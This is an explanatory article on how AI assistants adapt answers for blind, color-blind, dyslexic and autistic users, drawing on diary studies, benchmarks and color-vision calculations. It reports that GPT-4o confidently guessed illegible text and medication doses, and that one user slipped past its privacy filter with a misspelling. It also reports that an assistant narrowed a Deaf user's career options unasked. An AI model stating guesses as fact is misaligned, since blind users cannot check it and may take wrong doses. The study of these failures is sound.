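# How AI assistants should adapt to users with atypical perception or cognition

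## Access needs and how an assistant learns of them

The usual answers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini suit a reader who sees color, hears speech, reads several paragraphs easily and shares common social habits. A large minority of users differ from that reader in at least one way. Some are blind, color-blind or deaf. Others are neurodivergent, meaning their cognitive style differs from the majority's, as in autism, ADHD (attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder) or dyslexia (a lasting difficulty with reading and spelling). These users may have access needs, which are things a person requires to use an answer at all, such as text that software can read aloud or a chart that works without color. An assistant has to find out about a need before it can meet it, and then decide how much of the answer to change.

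### One chart, four readers

Suppose a user uploads a line chart of monthly sales for three products and types "explain this sales chart." An assistant would typically write four paragraphs, saying that the green line overtakes the red one in August and that sales "took off" after the summer, and put the monthly figures in a table.

An assistant's explanation of a chart can fail a blind user in several ways. "The green line" identifies nothing for someone who has never seen the chart. Blind people often use a screen reader, software that speaks on-screen text aloud or sends it to a braille display, one item after another, so a table of twelve months by three products comes out as 36 numbers in sequence. The user also can't look at the chart to catch a misreading.

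A color-blind user may have trouble only with the sentence about the green line overtaking the red one. If the answer had named the products instead of the colors, it would have needed no adaptation, assuming the chart labels its lines.

For a dyslexic user, any problem would come from the four paragraphs. Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) worked with disabled contributors at Microsoft to develop *DisaBench*, a test of disability-related harms in language models. They hold that overly complex text strains dyslexic readers, whether or not those readers expected it. But a dyslexic user who has the answer read aloud may find four plain paragraphs comfortable.

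An autistic user quite possibly needs no change to an answer about a sales chart, because reading one is not a social situation. Some autistic readers would prefer "rose 40% between September and November" to "took off", but so would most people who have to report the figure to someone else. It would be worse for an assistant that knew about the autism to simplify its answer, since the user may well do statistics for a living.

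All four users sent the same four words and the same picture, so the assistant cannot tell from the request which of them it is dealing with.

### Where the disability is

Writers on disability usually distinguish two models of it. In the medical model, disability is a property of a person whose body or mind falls short of the normal range, and the remedy is treatment or a device that makes up the difference. The World Health Organization took this view in 1976, defining disability as a restriction or lack of ability to act "within the range considered normal for a human being" (quoted in Wobbrock, Gajos and colleagues, 2018). In the social model, disability comes from surroundings built for other people. *Ability-Based Design*, the 2018 paper by Wobbrock and colleagues, illustrates the choice with a photograph of a man in a wheelchair facing a flight of concrete stairs, and asks whether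 the challenge lies in his inability to walk or in the fact that the stairs require walking.

WHO has since moved to a position between the two. Its 2001 classification treats disability as an interaction among a person, an activity and an environment, and its fact sheet *Disability* (2023) attributes disability to health conditions combined with environmental and personal factors.

The social model has an obvious weakness, since no redesign will let a blind person see a chart and a ramp does nothing for chronic pain. This weakness matters less for an assistant because it can change only its answer, so it needs to work out which part of that answer excludes the user. The medical model still applies when the request is medical, such as a question about how an ADHD drug interacts with another medicine.

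People also disagree about vocabulary, along partly similar lines. Some prefer "person with autism" (person-first language) because it puts the person before the condition and avoids reducing anyone to a diagnosis. Others prefer "autistic person" (identity-first language) because they see autism as part of who they are and think that separating the two implies autism is shameful. Kim and colleagues report that preferences vary by community and that neither convention is generally accepted. WHO's *Autism* (2025) uses both on the same page. An assistant can simply use whichever form the user has used.

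### Same diagnosis, opposite needs

A diagnosis is a poor guide to a person's access needs, which are requirements on the answer. Kim and colleagues observe that two people may both identify as Deaf and have very different access needs. *Design for User Empowerment* (Ladner, 2015) gives the example of VoiceOver, the iPhone's screen reader, which lets users set how fast it speaks. Many blind users prefer the fastest rate, which people who aren't used to it can hardly understand. So a woman who lost her sight last month and a man who has used a screen reader for twenty years may share a diagnosis but need opposite settings.

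Autistic people vary even more widely. The WHO reports that their intellectual functioning ranges from profound impairment to superior levels, and that their needs change over their lives. One autistic user may want every exception spelled out, while another may want only a three-line answer.

People with different diagnoses, or none, can also share a need. Wobbrock and colleagues describe SPRWeb, a tool that recolors websites to suit an individual's color vision. It helped both color-blind users and people with ordinary vision who were looking at a screen in glare.

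### How many people

The WHO estimates that 1.3 billion people, 16% of the world's population, live with significant disability. Estimates for individual conditions depend heavily on who counted and how.

Color vision deficiency has the most reliable prevalence figures, probably because a simple test with colored dots detects it. About 1 in 12 men have it, according to the National Eye Institute's *Color Blindness*. The National Library of Medicine's *Color vision deficiency* gives that rate for red-green deficiency in men of Northern European ancestry, compared with 1 in 200 women, and reports lower rates in almost all other populations. *Worldwide prevalence of red-green color deficiency* (2012), a review, reports rates of 4% to 6.5% among Chinese and Japanese men. If a chart goes to twenty men of Northern European ancestry, the chance that at least one is color-blind is 1 − 0.92²⁰, or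 about 81%. Many color-blind people do not know that they are, according to the National Eye Institute.

How common dyslexia is remains much less settled. Reading skill varies continuously, so prevalence depends on the cutoff an assessor uses, and commonly quoted estimates run from about 5% to 20%.

WHO estimates that about 1 in 127 people worldwide were autistic in 2021. Scimex's *Around 1 in 127 people globally is on the autism spectrum* reports that the previous estimate, from 2019 data, was 1 in 271, and that the researchers attribute the increase mainly to excluding studies that had probably undercounted. American figures are far higher. In *Prevalence and Early Identification of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues found autism in 1 in 31 eight-year-olds across 16 sites in 2022, with rates from 9.7 per 1,000 in Laredo, Texas, to 53.1 in California.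 They counted any child whose records contained a diagnostic statement, eligibility for special education because of autism, or a medical code for autism. Only about a third of these children had all three. Counting only diagnostic statements would have lowered the overall rate from 32.2 to 22.5 per 1,000.

A tighter definition can also lower a prevalence estimate. A study by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found fewer children with "profound autism" once the definition included scores for adaptive (everyday) skills, according to The Transmitter's *Prevalence of profound autism declines with new definition* (2026). Researchers who followed twelve successive birth cohorts in South Korea found stable autism rates, between 2.0% and 3.4% at age seven, and attribute the growth in diagnoses to better detection, according to CIDRAP's *Study uncovers no evidence of autism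 epidemic, despite claims*.

The gap between having a condition and having a diagnosis is widest for ADHD. Parents reported a current diagnosis for 11.7% of American children aged 3 to 17 in 2024, according to the CDC's *Data on ADHD in Children*, and earlier state estimates ranged from 6% to 15%. *Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder Diagnosis, Treatment, and Telehealth Use in Adults* (2024) found that 6.0% of American adults reported a diagnosis in 2023, and that about half of them received it at 18 or later. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence estimates global prevalence at 3% to 5%, according to the terms of reference for the British government's *Independent review into mental health conditions, ADHD and autism* (2025). Yet only 1.19% of people in England have a diagnosis in their primary care record, and only 0.05% of those over 65, according to King's College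 London's *ADHD may be under-diagnosed in adults across England* (2026).

An assistant that adapted only when a user named a diagnosis would miss many people. It would also favor users who live where clinicians diagnose readily.

### Universal design and ability-based design

Architects worked on a version of this problem before software designers did. Universal design, which grew out of architecture, aims for places and products that people with the widest possible range of abilities can use. Wobbrock, Kane and colleagues proposed an alternative in their 2011 paper, *Ability-Based Design*. They wrote that universal design has a "one size fits all" ring, and argued that such an approach suits door handles and building entrances but not computer systems, which occupy people's senses and attention for hours. Ladner calls this reading a misconception, because he takes universal design to mean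 offering options, such as VoiceOver's range of speeds. The two views are closer than they sound, and by 2018 Wobbrock and colleagues were describing their own approach as one way to achieve universal design's aims.

The 2011 paper contrasts the question "what can everyone do?" with "what can you do?" Ability-based design starts from the second and makes the system responsible for adapting. Its central concept is the ability assumption, something a user must be able to do for a product to work. An example published in 2018 is a public kiosk that tells visitors to "just touch the screen", which requires them to raise an arm, extend a finger, see the target and keep a steady hand. Similarly, the sentence "The green line overtakes the red one" assumes that the reader can tell green from red.

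Designing for an average user still relies on such assumptions. After a run of peacetime crashes following the Second World War, US Air Force engineers measured 4,063 pilots on 140 dimensions and built cockpits around the averages. Lt. Gilbert Daniels then took ten of the most important dimensions, allowed a generous margin around each mean, and found that no pilot fell within the margin on all ten. The crashes declined only after the Air Force made cockpits adjustable.

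Wobbrock and colleagues separate adaptable systems, which a user or caregiver customizes, from adaptive ones, which adjust themselves to the user's behavior. Their main example, SUPPLE, is adaptive. It put each user through short tasks of pointing, clicking, dragging and choosing from lists, built a statistical model of that person's speed, and generated the screen layout that the model predicted would be fastest for them. In a 2008 study, people with motor impairments were 26% faster and 73% more accurate with these layouts than with the manufacturers' own. Although SUPPLE had no information about either condition, it gave people with muscular dystrophy small targets packed close together and people with cerebral palsy large ones spread across several tabs.

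That is a strong result, but it may not carry over easily to conversation. Clicking performance can be measured clearly by time and errors, and the users knew they were taking a test. An assistant that has just explained a chart has no comparably clear way to measure whether the user understood it. The approach's advice on transparency transfers better. Wobbrock and colleagues recommend that users be able to see what a system has adapted and why, and to override it.

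### Four routes to an adapted answer

An assistant can arrive at a suitable answer to the chart request in four ways.

An assistant can give everyone an accessible default, with the main finding first, short paragraphs, and chart lines identified by product name. This requires no knowledge of the user, and it also helps people who don't know they are color-blind and colleagues who receive the answer from the user. But a default cannot satisfy conflicting needs. A blind analyst might want a full verbal account of every month, which many dyslexic readers would find hard to get through.

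The user can state a need, such as "I use a screen reader, so no tables." This instruction is precise and leaves little room for stereotyping. The 12 disabled adults interviewed in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) mostly stated their needs this way. The drawback is that the user has to know what to ask for and then ask for it.

A user can also name a diagnosis, as in "I'm dyslexic." This is easier for someone who doesn't know which format would help. But the assistant then has to decide what to change based only on what is generally true of dyslexic people, which may not be true of this user. If it makes a modest change and says what it changed, the user can correct it.

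The last route is inference, in which the assistant concludes from spelling, phrasing or subject matter that the user has a condition or need nobody has mentioned. Its main advantage, particularly for people without a diagnosis, is that the user doesn't have to do anything. But the user also has no say, and a wrong guess changes the answer for someone who didn't need it changed. SUPPLE avoided most of these problems because it measured the ability it was adapting to instead of guessing at an underlying condition.

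When these ways of learning about a user's needs conflict, the assistant should follow the user's explicit request. If an autistic user asks for a vivid metaphor for the August crossover, the assistant should give one, regardless of what it has learned about autism and literal language.

### Form and substance

Some of these routes justify larger changes than others. A change of form affects the length, layout, wording or medium of an answer but not its content, as when the assistant turns the table into a list or replaces "green" with a product name. A change of substance affects what the assistant recommends or how much it tells the user. Mistakes of form are usually easy to fix, because the user sees an odd layout and can ask for another. Users may not notice mistakes of substance, because they rarely see the advice that other people get.

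Kim and colleagues describe a Deaf user who asks about careers and receives a list of jobs that Deaf people can do. The assistant narrowed the options without being asked. In an example from Taheri and colleagues, a wheelchair user asks for wheelchair-accessible date ideas, so the assistant should narrow the options. Safety can also call for different content. A blind person who asks how to fry an egg needs a method that works without sight. Kim and colleagues warn about an answer that adapts the method dangerously, by telling the user to touch the hot pan to check.

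Shortening an answer can change its content as well as its form. If an assistant cuts the chart explanation from four paragraphs to one and leaves out a dip in July, the user learns less about the business than a colleague who got the long version. The assistant can keep the first reply short but still mention the dip and offer details on request.

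## Blind and low-vision users asking what a camera sees

Phone apps such as Be My AI and Microsoft's Seeing AI let a blind person photograph something and ask about it. They run on vision-language models, which take images as well as text and answer in text or speech. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini offer much the same service over live video. A user who opens Be My AI has in effect stated an access need, but a blind person using ChatGPT has to mention being blind, because sighted people send it the same kinds of photographs.

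### Listening instead of looking

Suppose a blind woman points her phone at a kitchen shelf and asks where the cumin is. The assistant describes a tidy wooden unit with about fifteen glass jars, mentions the warm light and the handwritten labels, and only then says the cumin is on the second shelf, near the right-hand end. A sighted reader would skip to the location, but she has to hear the whole reply in order and play it again if she misses the end.

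Reading by ear is slow even with practice. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which blind people spent an average of 106 seconds navigating search results, against about 36 for sighted people. Outdoors, listening to an assistant also competes with listening for traffic. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 108 studies, concludes that constant audio alerts can make a blind traveler's navigation worse. It argues that people still prefer white canes and guide dogs to electronic aids partly because canes and dogs leave the ears free.

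The woman in the kitchen also can't check the reply by looking at the shelf. If the cumin is really one shelf down, a sighted person sees the mistake at once, while she finds out by opening jars and smelling them. This is a nuisance with cumin, but she can't use smell or touch to check the strength printed on a box of tablets.

In *Sighted by Default*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the underlying fault sighted-default bias, the built-in assumption that the listener can also see the scene. They drew the idea from interviews with 15 blind and low-vision people. All seven who had used AI assistants complained of unreliable answers, and one described an assistant that guessed at what it couldn't make out without indicating this. According to Zhao and colleagues, long descriptions suit someone who can skim, confident claims someone who can check by looking, and slow replies someone who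 can safely wait. Slow replies seem out of place in that list, since a sighted person crossing a road couldn't wait fifteen seconds for an answer either.

To measure the bias, they used a narrower definition, counting responses in which the system introduced visual language that the user couldn't act on, such as "look at", "you can see" or a reference by color alone. In their trials, such language appeared in 89.8% of responses from Doubao, a general assistant with live video from the Chinese company ByteDance, and in 81.8% of responses from Be My AI, an assistant designed for blind people.

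### Two weeks of photographs

*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) followed 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks each in late 2024. Participants used VisionPal, an iPhone app the researchers built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The app described each photo in one sentence, and participants could then ask questions about the photo. They made 551 diary entries and asked follow-up questions in 375. One participant used the app to check on her guide dog while running on a treadmill, and another used it to find boxes while moving house.

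The first descriptions were very accurate. The researchers gave 3 points to a description with no invented details, 2 points if it had one, and 1 point if it had more. The average was 2.91, and 505 descriptions got full marks. The researchers limited each description to one sentence to encourage questions. This limit probably raised the scores, because a single sentence gives the model few chances to make an error.

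GPT-4o did much worse on the questions that followed. The researchers judged that the photo contained enough evidence to answer 549 of them. The model answered 311 correctly (56.6%) and another 35 incompletely but without error. In 122 cases (22.2%) its answer contained something false, and in 59 (10.8%) it declined to answer. The other 22 questions got an irrelevant reply or ran into a technical failure. Excluding refusals, irrelevant replies and failures, 26% of the remaining 468 answers contained false information.

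With a 22.2% chance of a falsehood per question, someone who asks three questions has a 53% chance (1 − 0.778³) of hearing at least one, if the errors are independent.

Users most often asked the model to read text, and its answers to these requests were the least reliable. It gave false information in response to 54 of 156 such questions (34.6%), including wrong temperatures and cooking times. It also confused medication doses, such as 100 mg and 200 mg. A listener is unlikely to catch such an error, because both are plausible doses. The model also made errors on about a third of questions about where things were, but it correctly answered 77% of questions about visual features such as color.

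GPT-4o mostly declined to read text when the content looked private, but when the text was illegible, it tended to guess confidently. It was also inconsistent about privacy, reading one participant a letter with details of his salary but refusing to read another's mail. A third participant got past the filter by accident when he misspelled his request. A blind person who can't get an assistant to read a bank letter may have to show it to a neighbor, so a refusal meant to protect the user's privacy can reduce it.

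Participants nevertheless rated the app's information 3.76 out of 5 for trust and 4.13 for satisfaction. Only 26 of the 446 completed entries got one of the two lowest trust ratings. Those ratings typically came from people who had discovered an error, either by acting on the answer or by asking someone sighted. One man asked whether his cheese had blue mold, was told it didn't, and learned from a friend nearby that it did. So errors usually lowered the ratings only when participants caught them. Each rating also covers the whole entry, including the accurate first description, which may have made the later answers seem more credible. One participant gradually stopped checking as correct answers accumulated.

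The researchers had told participants not to base critical decisions on the app alone. All the participants had experience with such tools, and beginners might trust the app differently.

### Nine behaviors for a visual assistant

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues argue that captioning a picture and helping someone who can't see it are separate skills. They break the second into nine behaviors.

| Behavior | Example |
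|---|---|
| Neutral, factual communication | Mentions a slice of pepperoni pizza without calling it delicious-looking |
| Adaptive communication | Asks early on whether the user prefers one sentence or several |
| Goal-oriented collaboration | Asks what the user wants to do in the kitchen before describing it |
| Guidance on image quality | Has the user turn a can slowly until the nutrition label comes into view |
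| Comprehensive information | Offers a best guess with a caveat instead of leaving out an uncertain item |
| Awareness of context | Notices that the user is eating and switches to hands-free listening |
| Privacy protection | Warns that an address is in view and explains how to move the camera off it |
| Open uncertainty | Expresses moderate confidence that fruit is ripe and suggests feeling and smelling it |
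| Graceful handoff | Admits that it has no manual for a device and suggests a specialist or the manufacturer |

The behaviors on privacy and handoff come from earlier research, and the other seven draw at least partly on the diary study. The researchers proposed them without testing them, and some conflict with each other. Asking about the user's goal adds a turn to the conversation, which several participants would have resented. A best guess is useful only if the caveat tells the user something they can act on. A blind person can check a piece of fruit by feeling and smelling it. But the researchers' example of a best guess is an apparent chocolate cake, with advice to check the label for allergens such as nuts. A blind user would have to photograph the label and ask the same assistant to read it, and the assistant did worst at reading labels.

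An assistant should describe images in a neutral tone unless the user asks for an opinion. One participant called it manipulative when the app described a "warm setting", because she wanted to decide for herself how to feel. But another participant, a sculptor, asked whether his pieces looked realistic or functional, and a list of neutral facts would not have answered him.

### How VIA-Agent shortens and filters an answer

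Zhao and colleagues built VIA-Agent around similar ideas and timed people using it. The system streams video and sound from a phone to an existing ByteDance model, which it adapts using only written instructions, worked examples and limits on the output. A developer could therefore copy the approach without training a model.

Suppose a user in a shop is looking for a particular shampoo. Before processing each new image, the model restates that goal and checks whether the task has changed. A sighted shopper distracted by a display can glance back at the shelf, but someone listening to a description depends on the assistant to stay on the subject. The model uses only the last two exchanges as context so that earlier conversation doesn't obscure the goal, and a separate memory lasts for a day in case of an interruption.

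The model then sorts the claims it could make by confidence. It includes high-confidence claims in the answer, adds uncertain ones with an explicit hedge only if they matter to the task, and leaves out low-confidence ones. If it can't identify something, it tells the user.

Finally, a hard limit cuts off the answer at 128 tokens, the word fragments in which language models produce text. The researchers chose that limit because earlier work had found that good navigation instructions usually take fewer than 100. VIA-Agent's answers averaged only 28.5 words in one test condition, so the instruction to stick to the goal probably shortened them more than the limit did.

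Nine blind and low-vision people tried VIA-Agent, Doubao and Be My AI in 243 trials across six walking routes and three object searches. They averaged 91.7 seconds and 4.3 conversational turns with VIA-Agent, compared with 116.7 seconds and 5.9 turns with Doubao. They rated their trust in VIA-Agent at 6.22 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.11 for Doubao. Phrases meant for somebody who can see fell sharply but still appeared in 31.3% of responses. Be My AI, which works from single photos, ran out of time in nearly every walking trial.

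VIA-Agent's confidence filter seemed to separate more reliable answers from less reliable ones. When identifying objects, its confident answers were right 96% of the time, compared with 81% for its hedged answers. Confident mistakes fell from about 11% with Doubao to about 3% with VIA-Agent.

Other results were weaker. Participants reached the target in 72 of 81 trials with VIA-Agent and 65 of 81 with Doubao, a difference that was not statistically significant. The mental workload they reported was not significantly lower with VIA-Agent either. Nine people can't represent the range of blind users, and the trial involved only walking and finding things, the tasks where a short instruction helps most. VIA-Agent was also too slow to warn of a passing bicycle. Half its responses took more than 2.8 seconds to begin, and one in twenty took more than 7.9 seconds.

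The best evidence that the rules themselves helped comes from a further test, in which the researchers removed one rule at a time on a cluttered indoor route. The average time was 96 seconds with all the rules, 132 without the rules on brevity, and 127 without the confidence filter. Removing the filter also lowered trust from 6.22 to 4.67. Both increases in time make sense, since a listener can lose half a minute to a long speech or a wrong turn.

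### How much to describe

The diary study suggests that short answers don't suit every blind user, despite VIA-Agent's success with them. The sculptor started 46 conversations, more than anyone else, because one sentence about a clay mug didn't tell him how large the handle looked beside the body. Another participant, a Paralympic athlete, rarely asked follow-up questions. She used other apps that gave her more detail at the start, and complained that getting everything out of VisionPal was "like pulling teeth".

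Their habits were very different, but both wanted more than the first answer gave them. A terse first answer also pushes users toward follow-up questions, which GPT-4o answered much less reliably than it described photos. But a longer description contains more claims that could be wrong. The right length depends on the task. Someone looking for a hotel door needs less detail than someone choosing a photo for a website.

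Some things are also hard to convey in text, however long the description. In *Touching or Chatting*, He, McCracken and colleagues (2026) taught 12 blind and low-vision people to understand violin plots and clustered heatmaps, two chart types common in science. Each participant learned one type from a written explanation and a chatbot running GPT-5.2, and the other from both of these plus a 3D-printed model to explore by touch. Participants preferred having the model, and explanations without it were weak on spatial layout. If a user keeps asking what shape a chart has, an assistant might do better to suggest a tactile version than to keep describing it.

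Google has tried letting users control the level of detail. *How AI tools can redefine universal design to increase accessibility* (Croak and Sepah, 2026) introduces Natively Adaptive Interfaces, a framework in which AI agents adjust a product to the person using it. In a prototype for reading web pages, one agent coordinates others that summarize or enlarge the text.

Ordinary audio description is a fixed narration track, so every listener gets the same amount of detail. With Google's prototype video player, a user can ask aloud for more or less detail while the video runs, or pause it to ask what a character is wearing. The player can answer quickly because it writes a dense index of descriptions for the whole video in advance, then searches that index when a question comes in. This requires having the video beforehand, which isn't possible for a live view of a street. For streets, Google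 has a separate prototype, StreetReaderAI, which keeps earlier views in memory. A user who has walked past a bus stop can ask where it was and hear that it is about 12 meters behind them. Croak and Sepah describe working with disabled people on the designs but give no measurements of how well either prototype served them.

If users can say how much detail they want, and change it from one minute to the next, the assistant doesn't have to guess from their blindness. It still needs a default, which developers could eventually set using preference data from blind users. Until then, a sensible default is to answer the question first, mention anything that could hurt the user, and then offer to describe the rest. In the kitchen example, the assistant would say where the cumin is and mention the knife lying in front of it. It would describe the warm light only if the user asked.

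### Chatbot text in a screen reader

Blind people also ask assistants many questions that don't involve a camera, and the answers can be just as hard to use. Kodandaram and colleagues interviewed 14 blind people who use chatbots and online forums for help with their computers. In one example, ChatGPT told a user to click the green button to share an Excel document, even though the user had said they were blind and asked for screen-reader-friendly instructions.

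The user in that example had disclosed the disability and stated the access need, but the assistant did not use this information. Giving the button's label or a keyboard shortcut would have solved the problem, just as product names would have identified the green and red lines on the sales chart. Phrases such as "click here" and "select that option" caused similar trouble because a screen reader does not indicate what "here" or "that" refers to.

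Some participants also complained about length. They asked for short steps and got paragraphs that mixed the steps with background information, so they had to rewind and listen again. Invented instructions caused even more work. If a chatbot mentions a menu that doesn't exist, a sighted person can quickly see that it's missing, but a blind person has to go through the program's controls one by one to be sure, and may first suspect their own mistake. Generic advice such as "reset to defaults" could also erase the accessibility settings that someone needs to use the computer.

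Most participants wanted numbered steps with one action in each, using the commands of their own screen reader. They also liked lists and headings, since a screen reader can jump from one to the next. One participant suggested that each step should include what the user should hear if it worked. Assistants should widely adopt this suggestion, because it gives a blind user a quick way to check the assistant's work.

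However, headings and lists help only if the app displays them properly. Chatbots usually mark headings with number signs and bold text with asterisks, which the app must turn into formatting. If it doesn't, a screen reader may speak the symbols aloud. Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) observed this problem in *Screen Reader Users in the Vibe Coding Era*, a study of 16 programmers who used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot with a screen reader. Copilot's ordinary message list works much like a web page, and one participant liked pressing H to move between headings. Many preferred a plain-text view that needed only the arrow keys, but it sometimes showed them raw markup and tables that were hard to interpret.

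A rule such as "always use headings for blind users" would help in some apps and add clutter in others. The app's developer knows how the text will appear and can best choose the format. An assistant that can't tell should probably write short paragraphs and plainly numbered steps, which work in either case. It can replace a small table with sentences that repeat the labels, such as naming each product's best and worst months, and offer the full figures as a list.

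The programmers also disagreed about having answers read aloud automatically. Some found this convenient for simple replies. Another wanted only a sound to signal that the answer was ready, because a long passage of speech was hard to follow.

### Visual errors in late 2026

GPT-4o is more than two years old, so the diary study's error rates describe an earlier generation of models. Current models are much better, but visual perception remains a weak point. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, more than half of them with images. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try.

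Kelly and colleagues also measured consistency. They put the questions in groups of four close variants and calculated how often a model would get all four right four times in a row. The five best models averaged 85.8%. Sixteen correct answers in a row is a hard standard, and a model with a 99% chance of getting each one right would meet it only 85% of the time. But a blind person who uses an assistant to read a pill box every morning needs roughly that much consistency.

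Models differed far more on the vision questions than in their overall scores. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra met the consistency standard on vision 90.2% of the time, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 69.9% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 62.4%. Across all 18 models, errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). When a model failed a question, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element 40% of the time. Such near misses are especially hard for a blind listener to catch.

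More reasoning did little to help with vision. Lowering Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low reduced its consistency score on mathematical and rule-following tasks by 42.4 percentage points, but reduced its vision score by only 3.1. If a model initially misreads a label, more reasoning will probably not correct the mistake.

These figures are not everyday error rates, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had gotten wrong during development. That makes the test harder than ordinary use. But the researchers didn't set out to collect the blurred and badly lit photos that blind people often take, which would be harder still for an assistant.

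Other recent tests show similar gaps. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), the best model scored only 45.3% on recognizing text in images. The eight models tested before GPT-6 Astra was added all failed the same 16% of the 2,876 items in every run, including most of the counting items. GPT-6 Astra then ranked first outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities but trailed Qwen-3.8-Max on color perception, so the best model overall isn't necessarily the best for a given question. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models and found that the most common single cause, at 21%, was missing a decisive visual cue, an omission that someone who can't see the scene has no way of detecting.

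Models lag behind people on some visual tasks, but not all. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions about spatial relations in real images, such as which object was closer, compared with 87.2% for human participants. The comparison is approximate because humans and models answered different sets of questions, but the result shows that models' spatial judgment isn't uniformly weak.

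Models also differ in how often they express doubt when they are wrong. Kelly and colleagues used a language model to label the failures, and it found doubt or alternative answers in 39% of the failures by Anthropic's models, 14% by Google's and 7% by OpenAI's. A second labeling model found less hedging, but the order of the companies was the same. Neither labeled the correct answers, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's models hedge more specifically when they are wrong or hedge more in general. VIA-Agent's hedges were useful because its hedged claims were wrong nearly five times as often as its confident ones. If an assistant sounded unsure about everything, a blind user would not know what to check.

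Since extra reasoning adds so little, a better photo will often help more. Of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, 16% involved something partly hidden or overlapping, such as keys bunched together on a ring. Before counting the keys, an assistant can tell a blind user that they overlap and ask the user to spread them out and take another picture.

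## A color-blind user reading a chart

A color-blind user can check most of what an assistant reports about a chart, except where only color connects a line to its name.

### What color-blind people see

The eye senses color with three types of cone cell, which respond mainly to long, medium and short wavelengths of light. The brain works out a color by comparing their signals. Most color-blind people have all three types, but one responds to a shifted range of wavelengths, which makes some colors harder to tell apart. Others lack one type. Very few have only one working type, or none, and see roughly in shades of gray.

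Horizon Lab's *Understanding and Modeling Color Blindness* explains that red-green deficiency affects mostly men because it comes from a defect on the X chromosome, and men have no second X to compensate. The most common form is deuteranomaly, a shift in the medium-wavelength cones. The effects below are for a missing cone type and come from *Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods* (Hayashi, Ozaki and colleagues, 2025). A shifted cone has similar but weaker effects, ranging from barely noticeable to almost as strong.

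| Cone | Shifted | Missing | Effect on colors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Protanomaly | Protanopia | Reds look very dark and blend with greens and browns; purple passes for blue |
| Medium | Deuteranomaly | Deuteranopia | Greens shift toward beige and resemble reds; brightness hardly changes |
| Short | Tritanomaly | Tritanopia | Blues drift toward green, and yellows toward pink or light gray |

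### How far red and green converge

Suppose a line chart of sales shows tents in red and jackets in green, using the default shades of Matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. A short calculation can estimate how different the two lines look to someone with deuteranopia.

Screens store each color as red, green and blue values from 0 to 255, but these values are not proportional to light. The first step converts each value v to linear light with the formula ((v/255 + 0.055)/1.055)^2.4, which holds for all but the darkest values. The second step applies a simulation matrix. Machado, Oliveira and Fernandes (2009), in *A Physiologically-based Model for Simulation of Color Vision Deficiency*, published one for each type of deficiency at severities from 0 to 1, where 1 means a missing cone. Their matrix for deuteranopia, rounded, is:

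- new red = 0.367 × red + 0.861 × green − 0.228 × blue
- new green = 0.280 × red + 0.673 × green + 0.047 × blue
- new blue = −0.012 × red + 0.043 × green + 0.969 × blue

The last step reverses the first.

| Step | Tents (red) | Jackets (green) |
|---|---|---|
| Screen values | 214, 39, 40 | 44, 160, 44 |
| Linear light | 0.672, 0.020, 0.021 | 0.025, 0.352, 0.025 |
| After the matrix | 0.260, 0.203, 0.013 | 0.306, 0.245, 0.039 |
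| Simulated screen values | 139, 124, 31 | 150, 136, 56 |

Both lines come out a dull mustard, with the jackets line slightly lighter. In the matrix, red and green light each add about 1.3 times as much to the new red value as to the new green value, so both end up with the same yellowish hue.

The straight-line distance between the two sets of screen values falls from 209 to 30. The difference under CIEDE2000, a standard formula for perceived color difference, falls from about 72 to 4.6. *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth* (Yue, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) notes that a difference of around 1 is often taken as the smallest that people notice under controlled conditions. Someone with deuteranopia could therefore probably tell two large patches apart side by side, but would struggle to match a thin line to a legend across the page. Even at half severity,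 the screen-value distance is only 57.

Colors in real charts can be even harder to tell apart. In one example from *Charting Public Health* (2026), an orange and a green differed by only 1.25 on the CIEDE2000 color-difference scale under simulated protanomaly.

Skipping the conversion to linear light gives a distance of 54 instead of 30, which makes the chart's colors seem easier to tell apart than they are. The mistake is common because a widely copied program left that step out, according to *Understanding Color Blindness Simulations* (2021). An assistant that writes its own color check should use a maintained library. The simulation shows which differences a person loses, but nobody can know how the remaining colors feel to them.

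### Use of color and contrast

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, from the web standards body W3C, have separate rules for two problems that people often mix up. One rule forbids using color as the only visual means of conveying information. The other requires enough contrast in brightness between content and its background, at least 4.5 to 1 for ordinary text and 3 to 1 for large text and for the parts of a graphic that a reader needs.

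The example chart passes the contrast rule because the red line has a contrast of 5.0 to 1 against white and the green line 3.4 to 1. It fails the rule on use of color because a reader can match the lines to the legend only by hue. W3C's guidance accepts a difference in lightness as a second cue if the two colors have a contrast of at least 3 to 1 with each other, but this red and green have a contrast of only 1.5 to 1.

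Contrast checks can't detect this problem because they ignore hue, as Zhuang, Echevarria and Akşit (2026) also point out in *Prompt-Driven Color Accessibility Evaluation in Diffusion-based Image Generation Models*. Conversely, pale gray product names beside each line would satisfy the rule on color, but many people couldn't read them.

### Describing a chart

A poor reply would be: "See the red line, which slips after August while the green line takes off." It leaves out the product names and the figures, and the user can't tell which line is which.

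A better reply would be: "Tents start on top at about 420 a month and fall to 310 by December. Jackets start at 250, pass tents in August and finish on top at 480. Both lines are solid, with tents in red and jackets in green." The user can now find each line by its position and values, and knows that line style won't help. This reply works for users with any type of color vision.

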